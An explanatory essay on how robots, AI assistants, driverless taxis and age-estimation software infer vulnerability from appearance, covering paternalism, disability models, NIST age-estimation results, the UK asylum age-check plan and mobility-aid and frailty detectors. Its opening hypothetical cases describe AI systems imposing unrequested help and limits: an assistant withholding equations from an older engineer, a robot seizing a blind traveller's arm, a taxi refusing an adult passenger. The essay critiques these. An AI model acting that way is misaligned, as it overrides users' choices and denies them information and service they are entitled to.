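# Inferring vulnerability from appearance and the risk of paternalistic AI help

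## When a machine treats someone as vulnerable because of how they look

Appearance-based inference means judging a person by what one can see or hear of them, such as their face, body, gait, voice or mobility aid. People do it all the time, mostly without noticing, and robots, vehicles, age checks and AI assistants increasingly do it too. A machine that classifies someone as a child, as old or as disabled may then treat them differently by slowing down, simplifying, refusing a service, or helping without asking. Engineers, disability scholars, gerontologists and moral philosophers have written about parts of this, often using the same words in different senses.

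Some invented cases give the definitions something to work on.

A blind woman is crossing a railway station she uses every weekday. A service robot detects her white cane, rolls up beside her, grips her forearm and sets off towards the lifts, although she wanted to take the stairs.

A grey-haired structural engineer joins a video call with an AI assistant to check a load calculation. The assistant speaks slowly, in short sentences, and leaves out the equations it shows to younger-looking callers.

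A woman of thirty-four, 1.30 metres tall, gets into a driverless taxi. Software connected to the cabin camera classifies her as a child, and the car will not leave the kerb until an adult joins her.

### From cue to response

Each case runs through the same five steps.

| Step | Blind traveller | Grey-haired engineer | Small passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a cue | White cane | Grey hair, lined face | Height |
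| Assigning a category | Blind | Old | Child |
| Inferring a need | Needs guiding | Needs slow, simple speech | Needs an adult with her |
| Changing behaviour | Robot takes her arm | Assistant slows down and omits the equations | Taxi stays put |
| The person's response | Pulls away and loses her bearings | Asks for the equations, twice | Calls the operator to argue |

The errors occur at different steps. The robot correctly recognises the cane and infers that the traveller is blind, but wrongly assumes she needs a guide in a station she knows by heart. The engineer has grey hair and, at sixty-six, might accept being called old, but his age doesn't show that he can't follow an equation. The taxi goes wrong earlier, when it assigns a false category based on an accurate height measurement, and its later steps rely on that category.

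A single trained model may turn video into behaviour without five separate components or a stored label such as "old". The five steps still help work out what went wrong, because one can ask what the system would have had to get right at each one.

Researchers on ageing have long described a similar sequence in human conversation. In the Communication Predicament of Aging model, the theoretical basis of the nursing article *Attention to Elderspeak*, signs of age lead a caregiver to expect incompetence. The caregiver then switches to elderspeak, which is simplified, sing-song or over-familiar talk directed at older adults. This limits what the older person can say back, and over time, according to the model, they lose self-esteem and abilities. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) relays an account in which the triggers include hair colour, wrinkles, voice quality and choice of words,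 all of which a camera and a microphone can pick up.

The political theorist Joan Tronto's account of care follows a similar order but begins differently. As Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) summarise it in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, a carer notices a need, takes responsibility for it, does the work, and attends to how the recipient responds. Tronto stresses the last phase because a carer who ignores the response cannot tell whether the care was any good. Her carer recognises the need by paying attention to one particular person, often by trying to take up that person's position. A machine that infers need from appearance relies on a category instead, which is quicker and requires no acquaintance with the person. The response then matters more, because it may be the person's first chance to have any say, but it helps only if the system can treat it as a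 correction. If the robot's software registers the traveller's pull as a stumble, for example, the gripper may close harder.

### What vulnerability is, and where it comes from

Vulnerability is a raised risk of harm, or a reduced ability to protect one's own interests. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* (Langmann, 2022) traces both ideas through successive versions of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on human subjects. The term first meant a reduced ability to give consent and later came to mean a heightened likelihood of suffering wrongs or additional harm.

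Pirni and colleagues argue that everybody is vulnerable, because no one survives or pursues their goals without depending on others. That seems true, and it is a useful check on the habit of dividing people into the capable and the frail. But it is not much help in deciding whether a particular traveller needs anything. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* objects that treating vulnerability as universal hides the needs that only some people have, in some settings.

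The philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds sort vulnerability by its source, and *Vulnerable Dignity, Dignified Vulnerability* sets out their categories. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and depending on others, and illness or extreme age may add to it. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's personal, social, economic or environmental circumstances. One kind of situational vulnerability is pathogenic, which arises from abusive relationships, injustice, or sometimes a response that was meant to help. Langmann gives the example of a hospital patient who is already vulnerable because of illness and dependence on staff. If the staff make treatment decisions without consulting the patient, even kindly, they add a new vulnerability.

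These sources can come and go. Langmann describes an older person with a walking aid going to a pharmacy. The person is vulnerable there if the entrance has only steps, but a ramp would remove that vulnerability without any change in the person. Langmann therefore rejects group labels in favor of the bioethicist Florencia Luna's view of vulnerability as layers that circumstances add and remove.

This matters for machines that work from appearance, because a cane or grey hair is at best evidence about the person, not about the ramp. The blind traveller was in no particular danger on her usual route. The robot's help pulled her off it and left her in a place she could not identify, which is a fairly pure case of pathogenic vulnerability. A better-designed system could also consider the surroundings, such as a closed staircase or a missing handrail, but it would then be assessing a situation,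 which is a different task from classifying a body.

### Paternalism and what it is not

Paternalism is interfering with a person, or acting for them, without their consent and for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry gives three conditions: the act interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the actor does it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. The definition doesn't settle when, if ever, such interference is justified, and philosophers disagree about this.

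The station robot easily meets the conditions, although a robot has no beliefs about anyone's welfare in the ordinary sense. To address this complication, *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) uses the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for cases where a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who does not know the action's aim or does not want it. The intention belongs to the people who designed and deployed the robot, so their decisions are the ones to assess.

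The engineer is a harder case. Slow speech on its own hardly interferes with anyone's liberty. Leaving out the equations comes closer, because withholding information that a person has a right to is one of the encyclopedia's clear examples of interference. He hasn't refused this treatment, since he doesn't know that the assistant talks differently to other callers, but the condition requires only that he hasn't consented, and he hasn't. Many of the changes that software makes for users' supposed benefit are probably similar, in that users don't object because they don't know about them.

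Accommodation, like paternalism, treats a particular person differently for that person's benefit, but the person has a say in what they need. The *General comment (2018) on equality and non-discrimination*, by the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, interprets the UN disability convention. It treats reasonable accommodation as a change that is needed in a particular case and does not place a disproportionate burden on the provider, who has to work it out in dialogue with the disabled person. If the engineer has some hearing loss and asks the assistant to slow down, the slower speech is accommodation, but the same speech rate is not accommodation if software chooses it because of his hair. García thinks that rejecting every adjustment of speech for older people goes too far, but also wants speakers to find out what suits each listener.

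The Committee also distinguishes accommodation from accessibility. Providers must build in accessibility features, such as ramps and audible platform announcements, beforehand and without regard to any one person's needs. The duty to accommodate applies when someone requests an adjustment, and also when a provider should have realised that someone had a disability that might require one. So a designer could not satisfy the Committee just by making a robot ignore white canes. The duty sometimes includes noticing the cane, and then requires talking to the person.

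Ordinary courtesy involves less than either. Someone who holds a door for whoever is behind them makes no judgement about that person's abilities, and the other person can easily decline. The same is true of a general offer, such as a robot asking every passenger at the station entrance whether they want directions. An offer that people can freely decline does not limit their liberty, so it does not meet the encyclopedia's condition of interference.

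Restrictions that protect other people have a different justification. If the taxi won't move because a passenger is holding a door open into a cycle lane, it is to protect the cyclists. Rules often combine the two justifications. The encyclopedia uses the term "impure paternalism" for rules that interfere with more people than they protect, such as an age check that holds up adults in order to shield children. The small passenger is held up by a rule that was never meant for her. John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind must justify it, whereas with a child the burden falls on those who object. If the software classifies her as a child, the burden shifts to her, and she has to argue for a taxi ride that any other adult would simply take.

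### Two models of disability

Whether people see a white cane as a sign that its user needs help depends partly on how they understand disability. The medical model attributes disabled people's disadvantages to the state of their bodies or minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry, few people defend this model outright, but many professionals unthinkingly adopt parts of it when they overlook how the environment contributes to those disadvantages.

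The social model attributes the disadvantage to the relation between a person and a society that excludes people with certain characteristics. Its best-known source is *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), which records a meeting between two British groups, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) and the Disability Alliance. UPIAS regarded impairment as a fact about the body and disability as something society imposes on top of it by isolating and excluding people.

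According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability, critics of the strong version object that impairments can be a disadvantage in themselves, whatever society does. Some go further and doubt that impairment is purely biological. For example, people may be more willing to count short stature as an impairment than unusual tallness because builders and manufacturers design for average bodies. The taxi passenger's height caused her no difficulty until someone wrote a rule that used height to judge age.

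A designer who assumes the medical model will tend to see the cane and ask what the robot should do for the woman, while one who assumes the social model is more likely to ask what is wrong with the station. In the 1976 booklet, both organisations also accepted the principle that professionals and others who want to help must be committed to disabled people's control over their own lives. The robot fails to meet that principle even if it takes her to the right platform.

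Ableism is stereotyping, prejudice or discrimination against disabled people, and ageism is the equivalent for age. Ghosh and colleagues use "ableist paternalism" for well-meaning ableism based only on the belief that disabled people need help because they are disabled.

### Error and disrespect

A system that looks for vulnerable people can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is judging a person vulnerable or in need of help when they are not, and a miss is failing to recognise a person who is. The traveller, the engineer and the taxi passenger all suffered false alarms. A miss would be the robot rolling past a man at the same station who is losing his sight, carries no cane and is walking towards an unfenced drop. Misses are easy to undercount because people the system never approached have no interaction with it to complain about.

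Designers can usually make a given detector miss fewer vulnerable people by accepting more false alarms, but too many false alarms can also lead carers to miss some of them. Langmann argues that if everyone over a certain age counts as vulnerable, the label no longer distinguishes anyone, and carers may overlook the people who do need special protection.

Help can be disrespectful even when the robot makes neither error. Suppose that one morning the stairs are closed and the blind traveller does need another route. The robot is right about the cane, the blindness, the need and the direction of the lifts, but it still takes hold of a stranger's arm without a word. *Offensive Beneficence* (Cureton, 2016) starts from this kind of puzzle, in which a helper may be sincere, have no wish to embarrass anyone and do some good, yet the person helped can still find it deeply insulting. One of Cureton's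 examples is a person who rushes to open a door for someone disabled and is then hurt by the cold reception.

Suppose a robot mistakes a man's folded umbrella for a cane and asks whether he would like directions. He says no and walks on. The robot has plainly made an error, but its question doesn't seem very disrespectful. A pitying tone could make it more so.

The account of discrimination given by the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities similarly covers people who are only presumed to be disabled, so being wrong about the disability is no defence. The Committee also treats intention as irrelevant to whether direct discrimination has occurred, so a good motive does not rule it out.

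Better sensors and more training data may reduce false alarms and misses, but they don't change a rule that makes the robot take hold of anyone it correctly identifies as blind. With that rule in place, a robot with a better cane detector will grab more blind people by the arm.

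## Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation software predicts a person's age from an image of their face, without identifying them. Laws that require websites to keep children out have created a market for it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the products and publishes the results. Age estimation is probably the best-measured kind of inference from appearance. It covers only the first two of the five steps, reading a cue and assigning a category.

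### From photograph to number

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, describes three steps of age estimation in a 2026 briefing. A camera takes a picture of the face, software converts the picture into a numerical representation, and a model trained on faces of known ages uses those numbers to estimate an age or age range. During training, developers adjust the model until its estimates for many labelled photographs come close to the correct ages. They don't have to specify which features matter, so the model may come to rely on skin texture or the shape of the jaw, but also on anything else in the pictures that correlates with age.

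Commercial products add components before and after the model. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) lists a detector that finds the face in the frame, a check that the face belongs to a living person and not a printed photograph, and a rule that turns the estimate into a decision. The rule normally uses a challenge age, a cut-off set above the legal age. For a legal limit of 18, the usual challenge age is 25, and anyone whose estimate falls below it has to prove their age some other way, for example with a document or a credit card.

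Face recognition is a different technology. Developers train it on pairs of photographs labelled by identity, and it compares a new picture with a stored one. An age estimator needs only one picture, which the operator can delete straight afterwards. (OpenAI's ChatGPT also predicts whether users are under age, but from their behaviour, not their faces.)

### How NIST scores the software

The most detailed public figures are in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a NIST report whose August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. NIST tests each one on about eleven million photographs from four collections: visa pictures from US consulates in Mexico, US arrest mugshots, portraits from US immigration offices, and webcam pictures of travellers at the US border.

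The main score for age-estimation software is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. If the software estimates one 16-year-old to be 14 and another to be 18, the mean absolute error is two years. It is also two years if the software estimates both to be 18, but an age check set at 18 would then let both children through instead of one. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore warn against using mean absolute error to judge age checks. For these checks, they report how often the software places people of a given age at or above a given threshold.

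The error terms are confusing because they depend on what the test is meant to detect. NIST tests whether a person is old enough, so it calls it a false positive when an under-age person passes and a false negative when the software sends an adult for further checks. If the aim is to recognise children, the first error is a miss and the second is a false alarm.

On the immigration-office portraits, which are posed and properly lit, the mean absolute error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 years for the most accurate algorithm to 5.9 for the least. On the border webcam pictures, where heads are often turned and faces badly lit, the error rose much more for some algorithms than for others. It went from 2.3 years to 2.4 for Innovatrics' newest algorithm, and from 3.3 to 4.3 for Yoti's. A buyer who looked only at the portrait scores could easily pick the wrong product for use in bad lighting.

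Scores have improved since then. NIST refreshed its results as recently as July 2026, according to Rijo. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade-press article on the May 2026 round, reports that average errors and demographic gaps are shrinking among the newest algorithms. Biometric Update's earlier article, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, puts the lowest errors for people born in West Africa at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men as of February 2026.

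### Who gets the larger errors

Software estimates young children's ages quite closely. The best algorithm in the NIST report was off by about four months for babies under one. Errors grow through adolescence, and POST cites Home Office guidance that the best systems are off by about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. The vendor Yoti reports an error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. Vendors choose their own test photographs, so NIST's figures are the safer guide to how a product will perform on other photographs.

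Errors are also usually larger for women than for men and vary by region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reports a mean absolute error of 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe and 3.3 years for women born in East Africa, based on good-quality portraits of people aged 14 to 30.

The gaps between groups can be far wider when software checks faces against an age threshold. Hanaoka and colleagues counted how many 17-year-olds the software would put at 25 or over. The German company Cognitec's 2025 entry made this error for no boys from Eastern Europe, about 4% of boys from West Africa and about 8% of girls from East Africa. An early entry from Neurotechnology made it for 6% of the Eastern European boys and 84% of the West African boys. No algorithm was best for every group and type of picture.

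Estimates also vary for a single person. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself almost every day since 2000, holding the camera in much the same way, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures. The estimates changed from one day to the next by roughly one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm. All six algorithms in the first round of tests overestimated his age, by around five years. Hanaoka and colleagues don't know why. Some people do look old for their age, but the researchers also suggest the software may be sensitive to something outside the face. In a one-minute video of one of the report's authors, the estimates shifted when he talked, smiled or frowned, and they tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

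### Older adults

Most buyers want to know whether someone is over 18 or 21. Hanaoka and colleagues remark that accuracy for older people therefore matters less in practice, and it gets much less attention. It would matter a good deal for a robot or vehicle that treated people differently if they looked old. NIST publishes the error at every age up to 90, using the Mexican visa photographs, and a few of the 2025 figures show how much the products differ.

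| True age | Cognitec | Idemia (first entry) | Incode (second entry) | Innovatrics (first entry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 70 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 90 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 14.4 |

*Mean absolute error in years, visa photographs.*

Innovatrics's error grows by about six and a half years between the ages of 80 and 90. That is roughly what one would expect if the software rarely estimated an age much above the late seventies, since each additional year of real age would then add most of a year to the error. If so, the software underestimates the ages of very old people, and a system meant to identify people over 85 would mostly miss them. The data for the oldest people are limited, with 670 photographs of 90-year-olds compared with nearly 65,000 of 50-year-olds, and they come from visa applicants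 in a single country.

A four-year error in estimated age does little harm if the category is simply "old". The engineer on the video call would probably have been spoken to slowly whether the software estimated his age at 62 or 70.

### A worked example

To see how an average error of a couple of years leads to wrong decisions, suppose the software is as likely to guess too high as too low, and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose also that the mean absolute error is 2.5 years at every age involved. The standard deviation of a normal distribution is the mean absolute error multiplied by the square root of π/2, which is about 1.25, so here it is about 3.1 years.

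Someone turning 16 will be estimated at 18 or over only if the estimate is at least two years too high. That is 0.64 standard deviations, and about 26% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. With a challenge age of 21, the estimate has to be at least five years too high, or 1.6 standard deviations, and only about 6% lies beyond that. But the higher cut-off also catches about 62.5% of people turning 20, who are over 18 but fall below it unless their estimate is at least a year too high.

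| Challenge age | 16-year-olds treated as adults | 20-year-olds treated as under age |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (no buffer) | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 21 | 5.5% | 62.5% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 94.5% |

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Someone aged sixteen and a half has about a 32% chance of being estimated at 18 or over. If the software overestimates 16-year-olds' ages by a year on average, with the same spread, the chance for someone on their 16th birthday rises from 26% to about 37%. Real error distributions can also be lopsided, as Hanaoka points out.

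A 20-year-old whose estimated age falls below a shop's cut-off can show a driving licence and buy the beer. NIST estimates how often adults would be sent for a further check like this, averaging over ages 18 to 71. For Cognitec's 2025 entry, the rate was about 14% with a challenge age of 25 and about 26% with a challenge age of 31. These false alarms are common, but each causes little trouble if the person has another way to prove their age, which asylum seekers often don't.

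### The UK plan for asylum seekers

When a young person arrives without identity documents and says they are under 18, officials must decide whether to believe them. In July 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, said AI would be the most cost-effective technology to help with these decisions. It began looking for a supplier that November and announced a contract with Cognitec in May 2026. Jha (2026) reports in *Classified Before Heard* that testing runs through 2026 and that immigration officers are due to start using the software at the border in 2027.

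A mistake in either direction can do harm. A child whom officials mistake for an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and face detention and forced removal, according to *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation Lighthouse Reports published in June 2026 with WIRED and The Independent. An adult whom they mistake for a child may be housed with children, which is a safeguarding risk to those children. People disagree about how to weigh these errors.

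The Home Office had already tested the technology. It refused a freedom of information request for the results, saying officials needed a safe space to debate the issue, but Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy of the internal report, dated April 2025. The testers ran seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits, with a smaller set of asylum seekers. The report mainly covers the best performer, which may or may not have been Cognitec's. On average, it estimated that 17-year-olds were over 18. It was less accurate on female faces, and its average error for Sub-Saharan African men and boys was double that for other groups. For Sub-Saharan African girls under 18, the average error was 4.6 years, enough for it to class a 14-year-old as an adult.

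The test included about 500 people photographed when officials first met them, which is when doubts about age usually come up. These conditions most resembled the planned use, but the testers understood them least. The photographs were routinely worse than those taken of the same people months later. The testers suspected that trauma and hard travel had also aged people's faces, but they couldn't separate that from the effect of poor photographs.

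Lighthouse Reports then examined NIST's (2026) report card for the version of the software that Cognitec submitted in April 2026, and extracted the numbers behind its curves for 16-year-olds and 25-year-olds. On the border webcam pictures, the software estimated that more than two thirds of 16-year-olds were 18 or over. On the better immigration-office portraits, it still did so for more than a third. Across all four collections, it classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, but less than a quarter of Eastern European ones. Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group whose age UK officials questioned in 2025, while Europeans made up less than 2%. The software did worse on boys in the border pictures and on girls in the portraits.

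As in the worked example, an unbiased estimator with an average error of 2.5 years would classify about a third of 16-year-olds as adults, since a typical 16-year-old is sixteen and a half. A rate of two thirds implies bias, because if more than half of 16-year-olds are estimated to be 18 or over, the median estimate is at least 18 and the errors must be mostly overestimates. With the same spread as in the example, the average estimate would have to be a little over 19. The border pictures seem to cause this software to overestimate young people's ages, and a narrower spread of errors wouldn't fix that.

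This result comes from a US webcam, and the Home Office may use better cameras or take more care over lighting. Its results could also be worse, since its subjects will often have just got off a small boat. NIST's curves for 25-year-olds are of little use for judging adults close to 18, so the analysis leaves out how often the software would mistake an 18- or 19-year-old for a child.

### Why a higher cut-off widens the relative gap

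One remedy is a challenge age above 18, which both NIST and the leaked report discuss. It isn't clear whether the Home Office will adopt one. Lighthouse Reports found that raising the cut-off reduces the number of children whom Cognitec's software classifies as adults. But a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be misclassified with a cut-off of 18, and more than ten times as likely with a cut-off of 24.

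Because of the shape of the bell curve, raising the cut-off can shrink the gap between two groups' error rates while increasing the ratio between them. Imagine two groups of 16-year-olds with the same spread as before. The software is right on average about the first group and makes the second group two years too old. With a cut-off of 18, it wrongly puts about 26% of the first group and 50% of the second above the cut-off, a gap of 24 percentage points and a ratio of about two. With a cut-off of 24, the error rates are about 0.5% and 2.8%, a gap of a little over 2 points and a ratio of about five. Very few of the first group's estimates fall that far out in the tail, so a two-year shift makes a larger proportional difference there.

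Both groups are better off with the higher cut-off. West African children have the most reason to want a challenge age of 24, even though West Africans would bear a larger share of the remaining mistakes than before. The widening ratio is a reason to also correct the shift between groups, which no single cut-off can do, but it seems wrong to count it as an argument against a buffer.

### Replies and objections

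The Home Office replied to Lighthouse Reports that the software gives officers additional information and does not replace or overrule their judgement. It said that in uncertain cases, officials will always treat people as children until a further assessment. It has also commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the test and trial reports independently.

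Cognitec said it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. It told the journalists it couldn't comment on some of the findings because it didn't understand where the data came from, and it made no further comment after they pointed it to the NIST page. It also said that every algorithm in the NIST tests has demographic biases, that these have complex causes, often image quality, and that its own bias is low compared with algorithms of similar accuracy. It is working on the problem through its training methods and more varied data.

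The August 2025 figures for the earlier Cognitec version give that comparison some support. Hanaoka and colleagues summarise the unevenness across six regions with a Gini coefficient, which is zero when all regions have the same error rate. For 17-year-old boys at a challenge age of 25, Cognitec scored 0.53, against 0.58 and 0.75 for Idemia's two entries and 0.66 for Regula's. Nominder's second entry, about as accurate on average, scored 0.34. Cognitec (2025) also advertised the best average ranking across both sexes and all regions. These results don't contradict what Lighthouse Reports found, because a product can rank near the top of the field and still classify a large share of 16-year-olds as adults.

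Other objections concern how the Home Office handled the plan. It disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment days before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects that ministers wanted to avoid a damning verdict. According to Cole, quoted in EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, the government reasoned that the members' expertise was too specialised to be relevant. He answers that the software interprets biological changes in appearance, and that the committee's background was in biological growth and ageing.

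Human Rights Watch and 62 other organisations asked the minister to halt the scheme and publish the test results, which the Home Office had called promising. They wrote that trauma, malnutrition and exposure to salt water age children's faces and will widen the error further. This is plausible and fits what the Home Office's testers suspected, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. The organisations also asked how a young person could see the estimate and contest it.

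Jha thinks the debate about accuracy overlooks when the software would be used. It would be used for the first decision, before anyone considers the asylum claim, before a social worker is involved and usually before the young person has a lawyer. That decision determines whether they enter the child or the adult system, and therefore whether a responsible adult sits with them in interviews. Weak evidence can do more damage at this stage than later, when other people could check it.

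### How well people judge age

The alternative to software is an officer judging age by looking at a face, and officers have a poor record. Under current policy, they must treat someone who claims to be a child as one unless two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest they are significantly over 18. In effect, this is a challenge age without a specified number. The person has no right of appeal and can only seek judicial review, in which a court considers whether the decision was lawful. The UK Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2021.

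The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration reviewed 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people in that sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. Jha also cites a count by three charities of more than 1,300 children wrongly assessed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. Official statistics reported by POST suggest a lower error rate. Officials initially assessed people as adults in 43% of 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026, and 17% of those they judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 later turned out to be children.

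The inspector's 22 out of 29 covers only people whose cases went on to a local authority, and those were probably the more doubtful ones. The 17% is likely to be too low, because a child who never gets a second assessment is never counted as an error. Neither figure is comparable to Cognitec's two thirds, because the NIST data give the share of 16-year-olds whom software classes as adults, while the official statistics give the share of people classed as adults who were really children. We would need the officers' error rate among all the children they see to know whether they miss fewer than the software does.

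Even that would not settle whether to give officers the software. Critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement. An officer inclined to believe a boy's stated age might change their mind on seeing an estimate of 22. But an estimate of 15 might help a tall boy with a beard whom both officers had judged to be an adult. A trial would have to compare the decisions of officers who see the estimate with those of officers who don't, on people whose true ages are later established.

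People's errors also seem to vary with the race of the person they are judging. The best-known study, *The Essence of Innocence* (Goff, Jackson and colleagues, 2014), tested 264 mostly white, female students and 176 mostly white, male police officers in the United States. In one experiment, students rated Black and white children about equally innocent up to the age of nine, but rated Black children less innocent in every age band from ten upwards. In another, students estimated the ages of Black, white and Latino boys aged 10 to 17 from photographs, each shown with a description of a crime. They overestimated the ages of Black boys described as felony suspects by about four and a half years, enough for a boy of thirteen and a half to be taken for a legal adult. Police officers overestimated by a similar amount.

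Each photograph came with an accusation of a crime, and the largest overestimates went with the more serious crimes. The figure of four and a half years therefore applies to Black boys under suspicion, and people might not overestimate the same boy's age by as much if they saw him at a bus stop. An asylum seeker whom officials suspect of lying about his age is arguably closer to the boy under suspicion.

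For *Girlhood Interrupted* (2017), Epstein, Blake and González gave 325 US adults a questionnaire about either Black girls or white girls. Respondents rated Black girls as needing less nurturing and protection than white girls and as knowing more about adult topics, with the widest gaps between the ages of 5 and 14. Respondents did not estimate anyone's age from a face, but their answers suggest that a person who knows a girl is ten may still expect her to need less looking after if she is Black.

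The students' four and a half years and the 4.6 years in the leaked Home Office report measure different things. The students' figure is an overestimate, whereas the Home Office figure is an average error that counts both overestimates and underestimates. The groups also differ, since the students' figure is for Black American boys and the Home Office figure is for girls from Sub-Saharan Africa. Both bodies of evidence do show a tendency to overestimate, because Cognitec's software overestimates the ages of West African teenagers more often than those of Eastern European teenagers. If officers make the same error, an estimate from the software could confirm their mistake when it ought to correct it.

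## Recognising disability and frailty from bodies, aids and voices

A system that looks for disability or frailty can use a person's mobility aids, gait, posture and speech, whereas an age check usually has only a face. Mobility aids are the easiest of these to detect, because a wheelchair is a large object with a fairly standard outline. Gait and posture are harder, because the software has to follow a body through several seconds of video.

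The way a person speaks is weaker evidence of what they need, and facial differences such as a scar or a drooping cheek are weaker still. Slurred speech may come from a stroke, cerebral palsy, a dental anaesthetic or a few drinks. A voice classifier can learn only the distinctions in its labelled recordings, and a label such as "slurred" doesn't show whether the speaker wants simpler words.

Some early work on detecting mobility aids was meant for robots that help people. In *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) describe software that uses depth measurements to sort people into five categories: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people in wheelchairs with someone pushing, people on crutches and people with walkers. They reasoned that some people need more cautious treatment because of impairment or old age, and that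 a robot should recognise this to offer assistance or guidance. The software only assigns the category, and the designers assume what people in that category need.

### A mobility-aid detector

In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detectors on video from a camera on a tall pole above a car park in Montréal. Annotators drew a box around each person and gave it one of nine labels, such as pedestrian without an aid, cane user, person walking with a walker, person in a wheelchair, or person pushing an empty wheelchair. Given a new frame, a trained detector returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

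The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the people in a category, makes fewer false detections and draws tighter boxes around them. The best detector overall, YOLOX, scored 72.2 for people in wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without an aid and 8.8 for cane users. No detector scored above 14 for cane users. Canes are thin and hard to see from a distance, and the detectors often labelled cane users as pedestrians without an aid.

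This was a fairly easy test. The team filmed everything in one day with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, and graduate students acted as the users. Long-term cane users probably move differently from students who have just started using one.

For an automated taxi that has to prepare a ramp or secure a wheelchair, it matters whether the chair is manual or powered. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, tested whether software could tell the two apart in 194 photographs. The best model classified 92.1% correctly, including about 95% of the manual chairs but only 84% of the powered ones. When the researchers excluded the 30% of photographs with the least confident predictions, accuracy on the rest rose to 98%. They suggest that the vehicle should take another view or ask a person to confirm when a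 prediction is uncertain, and that even a confident prediction should not directly operate the machinery.

### A frailty classifier

Frailty is a medical term for reduced physical reserves, which make a person more vulnerable to falls, illness and other stresses. In *The Gait Signature of Frailty*, McDaniel, Pal and colleagues (2026) filmed fewer than 70 people walking ten metres at their own pace, some with their usual walking aids. Software extracted each person's silhouette from the video, and a classifier took sequences of these silhouettes as input.

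The training labels came from a clinical assessment called the Fried phenotype, which counts five signs: unintentional weight loss, weakness, exhaustion, low activity and slow walking. A person with none of these signs is non-frail, a person with one or two is prefrail, and a person with three or more is frail. The classifier outputs one of these three categories.

The researchers report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Their best models scored about 0.78. Most mistakes were between neighbouring categories, and the models rarely classified a clearly frail person as non-frail. A later analysis, *Silhouette-Based Gaitomics for Frailty Assessment in Older Adults* (McDaniel, Roemmich and colleagues, 2026), compared the categories in pairs. The AUC was 0.833 for frail against non-frail people, though it varied widely between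 test groups, and 0.554 for prefrail against non-frail. The second figure is little better than guessing, and prefrail people are the group a screening programme would most want to catch early.

Slow walking is one of the five signs that define the frailty label, so the classifier is partly measuring one of the criteria for the label it predicts. It can detect weight loss and exhaustion only through their effect on movement. The study also excluded people with dementia and those with orthopaedic or pain conditions that could make taking part unsafe. That is sensible in a clinic, but it means the software has had little training in distinguishing frailty from a bad knee. In a railway station, it would have to classify many people with bad knees, and some with blisters or heavy suitcases.

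### What the cues leave out

Non-visible disability is the largest omission. In *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian collected 2,000 pictures, mostly from the internet, and sorted the people in them into children, elderly people, people with a disability and "non-vulnerable" people. The aids they counted as signs of disability were wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes. All five detectors they trained did best on the disability category, and the researchers attributed this to the regular shapes of the aids.

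This seemingly encouraging result depends on how the paper defined vulnerability. A deaf man, a woman with epilepsy and someone with severe heart disease would normally have been labelled non-vulnerable. A detector that repeated that label would be counted as correct, so its score doesn't measure how many disabled people it failed to recognise. The category for older people has a similar weakness, because it contains people who looked fifty or over to the paper's first author.

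Many conditions also fluctuate. McDaniel, Pal and colleagues note that frailty can be reversed and that people move between its stages at different rates. Someone with multiple sclerosis or arthritis may walk easily in the morning and need a stick by the afternoon. A system that classified them correctly in the morning and kept that classification would be wrong by the afternoon.

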